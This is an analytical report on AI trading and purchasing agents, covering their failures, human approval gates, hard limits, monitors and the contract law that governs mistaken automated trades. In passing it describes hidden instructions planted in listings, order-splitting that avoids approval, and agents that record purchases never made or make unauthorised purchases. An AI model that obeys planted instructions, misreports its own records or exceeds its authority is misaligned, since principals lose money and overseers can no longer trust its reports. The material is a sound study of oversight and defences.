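Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations may have filled the model's context window, so that it lost track of its original goals. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers to the public.

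### Newer agents, larger shops

Andon Labs' vending agents have improved a great deal since the first phase of Project Vend. By June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run a vending machine much better, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. About 25 journalists from *Fortune* had tested a newer agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff. That result is encouraging, but one forged letter is a much easier test than weeks of pressure from a newsroom.

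Vendo had more trouble keeping records. While handling dozens of requests at once, it lost track of some orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time. A trading agent with the same fault might record a falling share as sold when it still owned it.

*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that the best models could run vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025. The company's larger businesses, a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café that both opened in April 2026, were still losing money in September.

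The San Francisco shop started with $100,000 and was down to $60,000 after five months. Its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to the SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found an odd mix of games, books and soap dispensers, and no other customers. The Stockholm café took in $5,700 in its first weeks but spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setting up. It was still unprofitable by November and made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

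These losses are only partly due to the agents' decisions. Both businesses pay rent and wages, which a vending machine largely avoids, and a person might also struggle to make them profitable. The San Francisco agent also has human help. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still have to approve its decisions, and a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

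The cost of running the AI model is also a problem for trading agents, especially those that buy cheap goods. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a stronger model saved buyers about $2.45 per item compared with a weaker one. The stronger model is therefore worth using only if it adds less than that to the running cost of each purchase, including what it costs to run on deals that fall through.

### False and hostile inputs

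People can also deceive an agent without negotiating with it. A false listing misdescribes the asset or offers one that the seller doesn't have. Poisoned data, which someone has altered to mislead a model, distorts the agent's estimate of an asset's value. Either can lead the agent to buy the wrong thing even if it follows its trading rule perfectly. Hidden instructions are text in a listing or document that the agent mistakes for orders from its principal, and they may cause it to abandon the rule.

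False listings are dangerous because an agent looks for unusually low prices. Suppose 20 of 10,000 listings are false and all 20 are priced 40% below their estimated values, while only two honest listings have a gap that large. An agent with a 40% threshold would select these 22 listings, so 91% of its selections would be false even though false listings make up 0.2% of the total. A larger gap should therefore lead to more checks on the asset and the seller before the agent pays.

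Poisoned data can affect many purchases at once, and the later stages of the trading cycle may not catch it. A valuation method that ignores extreme figures gives some protection. If an agent averages five comparable sales and one is $100,000 too high, its estimate rises by $20,000. The median, or middle value, would usually move much less. But the median doesn't help if most of the sales are false or if they all come from one corrupted source.

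The data can also be false by accident. In October 2011, less than a year before its major loss, Knight Capital ran a weekend test with invented data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added checks to the system involved, but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It also had no way to test whether a system was using out-of-date data.

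Hidden instructions are a particular problem for language models because they receive their own instructions and the material they evaluate as the same kind of text. In Ross and colleagues' simulated share market, false comments caused agents to place many orders in the wrong direction, but the experiment doesn't show how often people plant such text in real markets.

Better models may reject more of these inputs, as Vendo rejected the forged letter. But an attacker can try again, and an agent that refuses 99% of 500 deceptive requests still accepts five of them. Spending limits therefore remain useful even when an agent is hard to fool.

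### What makes a loss worse

Similar mistakes can have very different costs. When an agent keeps repeating a mistake, a rough formula for the loss is:

loss = money committed per second × seconds until someone stops it × share of that money lost

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second for 45 minutes, and Knight lost about 7% of their value, or $460 million. At the same average rate, stopping the router after one minute would have kept the loss to about $10 million. Claudius also made a series of bad deals, but much more slowly, at the pace of office conversation.

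The formula doesn't apply to Lobstar Wilde, which made only one transfer. People on X alerted Pash quickly, but by then someone else owned the tokens and the blockchain had no way to take them back. Early detection is of little use when a single irreversible transaction can empty the account. Purchases of physical goods are often easier to reverse. The newsroom kept the fish but was able to return the PlayStation.

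An agent normally can't lose more than its account holds, but that may be more than the principal thinks. Pash put $50,000 in the wallet, and gifts from strangers raised the quoted value of its contents to several times that. An agent can also lose more than its balance if it can borrow, sell shares it doesn't own, or sign contracts. The onion contract would have exposed the shop to that kind of loss.

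Losses are hardest to detect early when each trade looks normal. Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, though they couldn't find the cause. An agent that overpays for houses, as Zillow Offers did, may get no such warning until it tries to resell them. If it buys ten houses a week and its first resale takes twelve weeks, it will own 120 houses before it has a sale price to compare with its estimates.

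## When should a person approve a transaction, and does approval work?

An approval gate might have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift, but approval takes time, and people often approve trades they should reject. Whether a gate is worth having depends mainly on how much a bad trade would lose and how often the reviewer would notice one.

### A rule for a single trade

Write *q* for the chance that a trade is bad, *L* for the loss that rejecting a bad trade would avoid, and *d* for the share of bad trades that the reviewer catches. Write *c* for the cost of the review and *s* for the value lost by waiting. A person should check the trade when:

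*d* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *s*

Suppose 2% of an agent's house purchases are bad, each bad one loses $15,000, and a reviewer catches half of them. A review then saves an average of 0.5 × 0.02 × $15,000 = $150 per purchase. If the review takes an hour of someone's time at $50, and the delay creates a 1% chance of losing a $2,000 profit to another buyer, it costs $50 + 0.01 × $2,000 = $70. A person should review the purchase because the expected saving is larger than the cost.

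For a $200 share order with the same *q* and *d*, if a bad order would lose half the money, *L* is $100 and a review is worth $1. At $50 an hour, $1 pays for 72 seconds of a reviewer's time, and the price may move while the order waits.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule for agents that decide for themselves when to ask. The agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake). The rule above reduces to this one when the reviewer catches every mistake and waiting costs nothing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also accounts for delay, and compares asking with letting the agent search a little longer for the answer. For example, an agent unsure of a house's floor area could check the tax records before asking anyone.

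The rule doesn't count the profit lost when the reviewer rejects good trades by mistake. If the reviewer rejects a fraction *f* of good trades, and each would have earned *G*, this adds *f* × (1 − *q*) × *G* to the cost of review. If *G* is $2,000, rejecting just over 4% of good houses cancels the $80 advantage of review.

A reviewer who replaces the agent's judgement has an even harder job than one who only vetoes its worst trades. The model in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, so the reviewer's accuracy must exceed the agent's by at least the cost of asking divided by the loss from a mistake. If asking costs 0.5% of that loss and the agent judges 98% of houses correctly, the reviewer would have to judge at least 98.5% correctly.

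Someone also has to estimate *q* for each trade, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, then choose whether to act or ask. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point only at 91%. Across all models and conditions, two-thirds of the models' estimates of their own accuracy were too high. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as asking and let it reason more, it made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. These are small or older models, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better.

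Ordinary code can decide which trades need approval more predictably than the agent can, using facts such as the size of the order or the gap between estimated value and listed price. An agent that relies on a bad record will be most confident about the trades with the largest gaps.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the agent places 500 of the $200 share orders each month and 2% of them are bad. It loses an average of $1,000 a month, yet no single order justifies a review. If the mistakes are unrelated, the principal is right to leave the orders unreviewed, because each review would cost more than it saves on average, no matter how many orders there are.

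But the same 2% could come from one fault, such as a wrong exchange rate, that ruins every order in one month out of 50. The average loss is still $1,000 a month, but the full $50,000 is lost in a single month. The rule still values each review at $1 because it treats each order separately, but catching the first bad order could save the principal from the other 499.

A cumulative hard limit solves this without a reviewer. If code stops the agent after it loses $2,000 in a month, the fault costs about $2,000. When mistakes are unrelated, the agent would reach that limit in fewer than one month in 200, so the limit would rarely interrupt normal trading. Losses on goods such as houses and second-hand items can stay hidden until resale, so for these the code should cap total spending or the number of unsold items.

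Cumulative limits also prevent an agent from avoiding approval by splitting a purchase. If only orders above $500 need approval, an agent can spend $1,000 without it by placing five orders of $200. This can happen without being designed to avoid approval, since programs routinely split large orders to get a better price.

A person who sees only the latest request can easily miss that it completes a series of actions the user has forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the person can't see the problem from the request. Similarly, a trading agent's tenth request to buy $500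 of the same share looks like its first, even if the principal wanted no more than $3,000 in any one company and this purchase would bring the total to $5,000.

Code can track such a sequence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that recorded where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, one agent completed an unsafe action in 5.0% of test runs, down from 43.3%.

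An expensive mistake at Citigroup in London shows the difference between a hard limit and a request for confirmation. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 alerts, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England counted 65 of the alerts as hard blocks, and the trader overrode all the others.

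The hard blocks removed $248 billion. The trader then clicked OK on a final confirmation that showed about $196 billion, over 3,000 times the intended amount. Other automatic controls held back most of the rest, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. It lost $48 million. The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of such an order, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. A limit of $1 billion would have stopped the whole order without anyone reading a warning. The trader was checking their own order, so a second person might have done better.

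### How many bad trades do people catch?

Recent experiments with AI agents give very different values for *d*. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, in areas that included purchasing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and one routine permission request in each session was replaced with a dangerous command. The last column of the table applies each catch rate to the house example, where a review costs $70.

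| Test | Bad requests | Share caught | Value of a house review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | $135 |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 6 of 12 | 76% | $228 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | $180 |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 1 per session | About 17% | $51 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 1 per session | About 5% | $15 |

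Reviewing the house purchase is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches more than 23% of bad purchases. The catch rates in the first three rows are above that, but people probably look harder when a third or half of the requests are bad. Bad trades should be much rarer in practice, so Anthropic's test is more realistic in this respect, but its testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

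People also rejected requests they should have approved. In Yan's group that had to approve every action, about 6% of the required actions did not go ahead. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers rejected 8% of legitimate requests with the ordinary prompt and 14% with the summary. At any of these rates, mistaken rejections would make the house reviews cost more than they save. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a reviewer with doubts about a house can ask for an inspection instead of refusing.

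Better information seems to improve *d*. Hossain and colleagues tested a summary that repeated the user's original restriction, showed the exact action, and explained its combined effect with earlier steps. Most of the improvement over an ordinary prompt came from giving people more facts. A plain list of the same facts in time order let reviewers catch 67.5% of unsafe requests, and the further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance. The summary also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

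The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully as requests pile up. Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Some users choose to approve everything automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files, and this choice played a part in 80 of them.

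Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how reviewer fatigue affects safety. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable after 50 reviews. With that capacity, sending 64% of actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test it on people. But if fatigue works roughly like this, each approval makes later reviews less reliable, which the rule does not account for. For example, if a day of share prompts reduced the proportion of bad houses the same person catches from 50% to 40%, each house review would be worth $30 less.

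A reviewer can also run many checks and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected its output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on other tasks.

### Evidence from banks

Professionals might do better, because they know the subject and have more to lose. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested this with 27 experienced bankers at a German savings bank. An AI model estimated the default risk of personal loans, and the bankers made the final decision on whether to recommend investing in each one. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation that the researchers picked for payment.

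The bankers did not follow the AI's recommendation 30% of the time, so they were not simply accepting whatever it recommended. But their final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. That difference could be due to chance, since the reported figures are roughly consistent with anything from 8 points worse to 2 points better.

One likely reason is that the bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI did. A person who sees only an agent's inputs and agrees with its arithmetic adds little.

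In a larger experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, and were equally likely to follow it whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. Discrimination is a different problem from a bad valuation and may be harder to recognise in a single case, but the professionals still did not provide the protection expected of a reviewer.

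Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. This matters for an approval gate because "Approve" usually takes one click and "Reject" may require an explanation.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four involved experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, and the studies with the clearest bias often used online workers who had little reason to care about the outcome. A person reviewing purchases made with their own savings may therefore be more careful than most people in these experiments, at least for the first few purchases.

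### AllPath, with and without approval

None of these experiments followed a trading agent over time. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal agent that ran first with approval and then without it. AllPath uses Claude models to trade shares with simulated money at live prices. It follows strategy files that state why it holds a share and when to buy or sell. Each night it reviews the day and can propose changes to these files.

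Code checks every proposed change and rejects it if someone has edited the file since the agent read it, if the version number doesn't increase, or if the change would affect who must approve trades or whether the strategy is active. The agent therefore can't give itself more freedom, but it can rewrite its reasons and rules for trading.

From 11 to 27 August 2026, Zhang approved four of the agent's six nightly proposals and vetoed two. All six had passed the code checks. The vetoed proposals were to buy shares in the chipmakers TSMC and Nvidia. In both cases, the share price had risen too far for the agent's planned purchases to go through, so the agent proposed buying near the new price. Zhang believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. This was a disagreement about the market, which no code check could have detected.

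One approved change corrected a serious error in a rule meant to stop the agent from adding to its Nvidia holding once it reached 12% of the account. The rule set the limit at 12, but the program recorded 12% as 0.12, so the limit would never have applied. The agent found the error itself, and requiring approval can also delay useful repairs like this one.

Zhang then let nightly changes take effect automatically for five weeks, until 2 October. The agent made 56 changes across two accounts, and the code checks rejected none of them. Zhang could still change the strategies through a separate chat, and later used it to remove 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added. The median rule lasted eight days before removal.

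The removal of 11 of the 19 rules doesn't show that all 11 were bad. Four were copies of one rule that the agent added to four strategies on the same night, and Zhang removed all four on the same day, so the 11 removals reflect at most eight separate decisions. Zhang also notes that an owner may remove a rule while reorganising a strategy for other reasons.

With approval, a proposal waited a median of 8.8 hours. Much of that wait probably had no effect on trading, since the agent made its proposals after the market closed. Without approval, the rules that Zhang later removed had operated for a median of eight days. Six decisions in two and a half weeks is also a light workload. Approval seems to be little burden for changes to a strategy, as opposed to individual trades.

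Some of the worst failures passed every check. Four strategies stayed marked as drafts for days, so the program did not monitor them and their stop-losses (orders to sell after a large fall) were inactive, but the screens showed them as normal. Another time, the broker's system returned a message without an order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. As a result, five rules that could act only once were used up on trades that never happened. Zhang found both problems by reading the records. Approving proposals would not have revealed either one, because the errors were in the account information rather than the proposals.

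AllPath had one operator, the paper's lead author. The run lasted seven and a half weeks, the market changed between the two periods, and nobody could lose real money. Zhang does not report the account's return, so the vetoes may have raised or lowered it.

### Arguments against approval

Delay can make approval pointless. The riskless basketball trades on Polymarket lasted a median of 16 seconds, and reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' test took a median of 16 seconds to answer the simplest prompt. If the principal is asleep, *s* is the whole value of the trade. This is a good argument against requiring approval for each fast trade, but not against requiring approval of the strategy beforehand. The argument is weak for houses, which sell slowly.

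A second objection is that approval can make people feel safer than they are. Yan's participants reported similarly high levels of control in all three versions of the test, although the share of unwanted actions they blocked ranged from 40% to 60%. In Normann, Rulié and colleagues' *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people handed over more pricing decisions to an algorithm when they could override it. The savings bank's customers were more willing to follow the AI's investment advice when a banker had been involved, mainly because they found this more reassuring. A person who trusts a weak approval step may give an agent more money than they would with no approval step.

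Supporters of approval can reply that imperfect reviewers still stop some mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They avoided these designs largely by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, though they paid less attention to the rest of the page. An automated check could handle routine requests and leave unusual ones to the person. But it needs to be sufficiently independent of the agent, or it may share the agent's blind spots, as Project Vend's AI manager did.

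Approval can also leave a person with the blame but no real control. Someone who has to approve 200 orders in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and can't investigate any of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the person's reasons, and its behaviour to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. Clicking "approve" on a prompt that hides the relevant facts meets neither condition.

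A firm should give reviewers enough time, information and authority to refuse trades, then test whether they use them. To estimate *d*, the share of faulty trades a reviewer rejects, the firm can mix fake trades with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewer rejects. If the fakes are too common, they will make the reviewer more alert than usual and the estimate will be too high.

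### Which trades should a person approve?

The principal can supervise an agent by approving each trade, approving a strategy in advance, approving only exceptions, or reviewing trades afterwards with the power to halt the agent.

| Form of oversight | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each trade | Trades are few, large and slow | The reviewer tires or causes delays |
| Approve a strategy | Code can enforce the plan | The agent may faithfully follow a bad plan |
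| Approve exceptions | Code can recognise unusual trades | Bad trades can look normal |
| Review afterwards | Mistakes are small and show up quickly | Earlier losses remain |

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual actions. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach, so these figures don't prove that people are better at finding dangerous plans than dangerous actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that experienced developers tend to assume an agent will do what its plan describes.

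This is why code has to enforce the plan. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,627 positions that four agents took, about four-fifths of them with simulated money. Each position had a stop, the price at which the system should close it to limit the loss. About 97.5% of the agents' total losses fell within these limits. But the busiest agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade after fees, so following the rules did not make its strategy profitable. A configuration setting also switched off the automatic stops from 13 to 25 August, during a move to new infrastructure. The researchers work for the company that sells the agents, though they published the trade records.

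Having a person approve exceptions saves attention only if exceptions are rare. Yan let one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, deleting things, sending messages and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. The group that had to review every action approved only 40% of the unwanted ones. Yan's test can't explain the difference, but "ask" was clearly less cautious than it appeared. A more specific rule, such as "ask above $500 or when buying from a new seller", would settle more cases in advance.

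A person should approve each house purchase, because the sums are large and the sale leaves time for review. The reviewer should preferably have evidence the agent did not, such as an inspection. The company also needs a hard limit on the number of unsold homes and regular comparisons of its estimates with resale prices, to guard against a mistaken forecast for the whole market.

For heavily traded shares, the principal should approve the strategy and its hard limits, whatever confirmation settings the broker's app offers. A person can then review only unusual orders. If a check costs $2 and a bad order loses half the money, then under the rule a review is worthwhile for orders above $400 when the reviewer catches half the bad ones, or above about $1,470 at the 13.6% average catch rate in Anthropic's test. These thresholds should be higher for most such shares, because most bad orders would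 lose far less than half the money. Daily reviews suit shares because prices are public and the agent can usually sell quickly, but code should be able to halt trading between reviews.

Token trades need stricter limits in advance, because a mistake is often permanent. Suppose an agent holds $50,000 and there is a 0.1% chance that a request to send all of it is a mistake. If the reviewer catches half of such mistakes, the review saves $25 on average, while a minute of attention costs less than $1. The agent could trade small amounts of approved tokens on its own, but a large transfer, a new token or an unfamiliar recipient would require approval. The rest of the money should stay in a wallet the agent can't use, so a mistaken approval can't send it.

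## Who is bound by an agent's mistaken trade, and who pays?

A principal may try to escape a mistaken trade that got past every check by arguing that no person agreed to it. This rarely works, because two programs can form a contract without their principals knowing at the time, and the principals must honour it unless some other rule releases them.

### Contracts that no person has read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute on electronic contracts for US states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, lets programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions.

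UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It explicitly covers software that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models often do.

| Question | US act | UNCITRAL model law |
|---|---|---|
| Can a contract form with no person aware of it? | Yes (section 14) | Yes (article 5) |
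| Whose action is it? | The person who acted, including through software (section 9) | Whoever the parties' agreed procedure identifies, or else the person using the system for that purpose (article 7) |
| What if the action was unexpected? | No special rule | The other party sometimes can't rely on it (article 8, optional) |
| What if someone made an error? | A person who errs when dealing with a program can sometimes cancel (section 10) | Left mainly to other law |

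Section 10 mostly protects people who mistype an order on a website that gives them no chance to correct it. To use that protection, they have to report the error promptly and give up anything they received. A principal whose own agent errs while trading with another program normally has to rely on the general law of mistake.

Under the model law, an agent's action can be attributed to its user even if the result was unexpected. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These rules only establish whose offer it was. Other law governs whether that person can escape the contract or recover the loss. The model law also does not cover claims against the company that supplied the system.

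Article 8 protects a principal who could not reasonably have expected the agent's action, if the other party knew or should have known that the principal did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude this protection. It may also weaken as people learn more about agents' mistakes because, under UNCITRAL's guide, information about how a system works is relevant to what its user could have expected. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* already warns customers that agents "may behave in unexpected ways", but a court would have to decide whether such a general warning makes a particular mistake foreseeable.

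### A wrong price or a bad bargain

Courts have long distinguished a mistake about a contract's terms from a mistake about whether the contract is a good idea. Suppose a seller means to charge $5 a piece but writes $5 a pound, and three pieces weigh a pound. A buyer who knows what the seller meant can't insist on the lower price.

In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats and then refused to complete the deal, saying the contract was for old ones. The court held that a seller has no duty to correct a buyer's false belief about the oats. The trainer could get out of the contract only if the seller knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

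This distinction matters a great deal for agents that trade on gaps between estimates and prices. If an agent offers $300,000 for a house because its model missed a cracked basement, it has made a bad bargain, and the principal normally has to pay unless the seller misled the agent. If the principal approved an offer of $30,000 for a plot of land and the agent sent $300,000, the mistake is about the price, and the principal has a better argument for not paying. The law of mistake would therefore have done little for Zillow, because the company offered the prices it meant to offer.

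Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party made a mistake about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied these rules to trades between two programs at about 250 times the market rate.

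Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making (continuously offering to buy and sell) on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its buy and sell orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Over the next six days, the old orders ran out.

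B2C2, another market maker, used a program that based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. The program needed prices to run, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if the orders disappeared. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Two other traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April, the exchange's software used the few remaining orders to value their positions and calculated that they might not be able to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's once the cheaper offers had gone. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

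Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's user agreement, a filled order was "irreversible". In a separate risk statement on its website, Quoine had said that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make that statement part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken and B2C2 knew it.

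Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court first had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges looked to the programmer, Boonen. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so each did only what someone had designed it to do. The four judges considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. If only his knowledge when writing it had counted, a trader could discover an error later and leave the program running to exploit it.

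The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They concluded that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he had not thought about forced purchases by borrowers. The majority also held that the buyers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

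The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, argued that the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. This was easy to answer because early the next morning B2C2's Boonen had sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades because the error was obvious and nobody had argued that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards, and that the traders had chosen a system in which no person would review each deal.

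The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, but it favours a programmer who never considers why someone might accept an absurd price. Mance's rule produces a fairer result here, but it would be harder to apply to a price only twice the normal one. Undoing automated trades can also quickly become complicated. B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades.

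### Agents that choose their own prices

If an agent built on a language model offers ether at 10 bitcoin, perhaps no programmer chose that price. The model's developer may never have considered ether, and the principal may have typed only "get me a good deal". The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* asks whether it goes too far to attribute an autonomous system's decisions to its user's intention, and quotes L. H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions cannot support a contractual promise.

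Courts could look at the principal's instructions instead of the program's code. Suppose a principal tells an agent to buy anything listed 90% below its estimated value. Most such listings are probably typing errors or scams, so a court applying the majority's test could find that the principal meant to exploit mistakes. A court would rarely infer this from a 10% threshold. The trades with the largest gaps between estimated value and price, which look most profitable, would therefore be the easiest for the other side to undo.

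Before buying, an agent built on a language model might write in its log that a price "looks like a typo", but no person knows this until someone reads the log. No court appears to have ruled on whether such written reasoning counts as the principal's knowledge. It may not if the law treats the agent as a mere tool, although a court could treat a principal who deliberately avoids the logs as knowing what they contain. Mance's test largely avoids the problem because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have concluded. UNCITRAL considered including guidance on users' state of mind in its model law but left the matter to judges.

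Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with unexpected outputs without a special regime. *Quoine* partly supports this, since all five judges applied existing principles. But they reached opposite answers on the same facts, so under flexible principles a principal may not know in advance whether a trade will stand.

### Cancellation rules and final transfers

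An exchange can avoid most of these arguments by setting rules in advance for cancelling erroneous trades. After the Flash Crash of 2010, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, without establishing what anyone knew. Any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a trader who had sold at a 59% discount got no relief. A rule based on price also doesn't help an agent that buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at the normal price.

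The model law leaves such rules in place. Quoine might have won if it had made its cancellation clause part of the contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms that companies could use for automated contracts (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

Quoine was able to reverse the trades because it kept its customers' balances on its own system. No operator can do this on a public blockchain.

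Even when a transfer is final, a court can order the recipient to pay the money back. Mance cited an English case from 2004 in which the buyer of a car also received a valuable number plate by mistake. The court required him to pay for the plate, which he could easily have returned. A principal whose agent sends the wrong tokens might have a similar claim, but it is worth little if nobody can identify the recipient. The claim is also weaker when the agent paid too much under a valid contract. In Quoine, the majority held that B2C2's gain was not unjust because it came from valid contracts.

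### Five possible payers

Suppose a principal tells an agent to buy 1,000 tokens at about $5 each. The agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $50 each, and a seller accepts. The principal has paid $50,000 for tokens worth $5,000, a loss of $45,000, and the trading platform has no rule that lets it cancel the trade.

The principal bears the loss first, having chosen the agent, been able to limit what the agent spent, and stood to keep any profit. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Finder reviewed the terms of five brokers (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer, according to K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026). Businesses can also be responsible for what their software tells customers. *Who Pays When Your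 AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information.

This is harsher on a private customer, who can't inspect the model and may never have wanted the purchase. *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* (Mavrou) reports one user's claim that an agent signed them up for a $2,997 course after watching three videos. If a human assistant did this, the user could argue that the assistant had no authority to buy the course. That defence is harder with software because US agency law treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*), so the purchase looks more like the user's own act.

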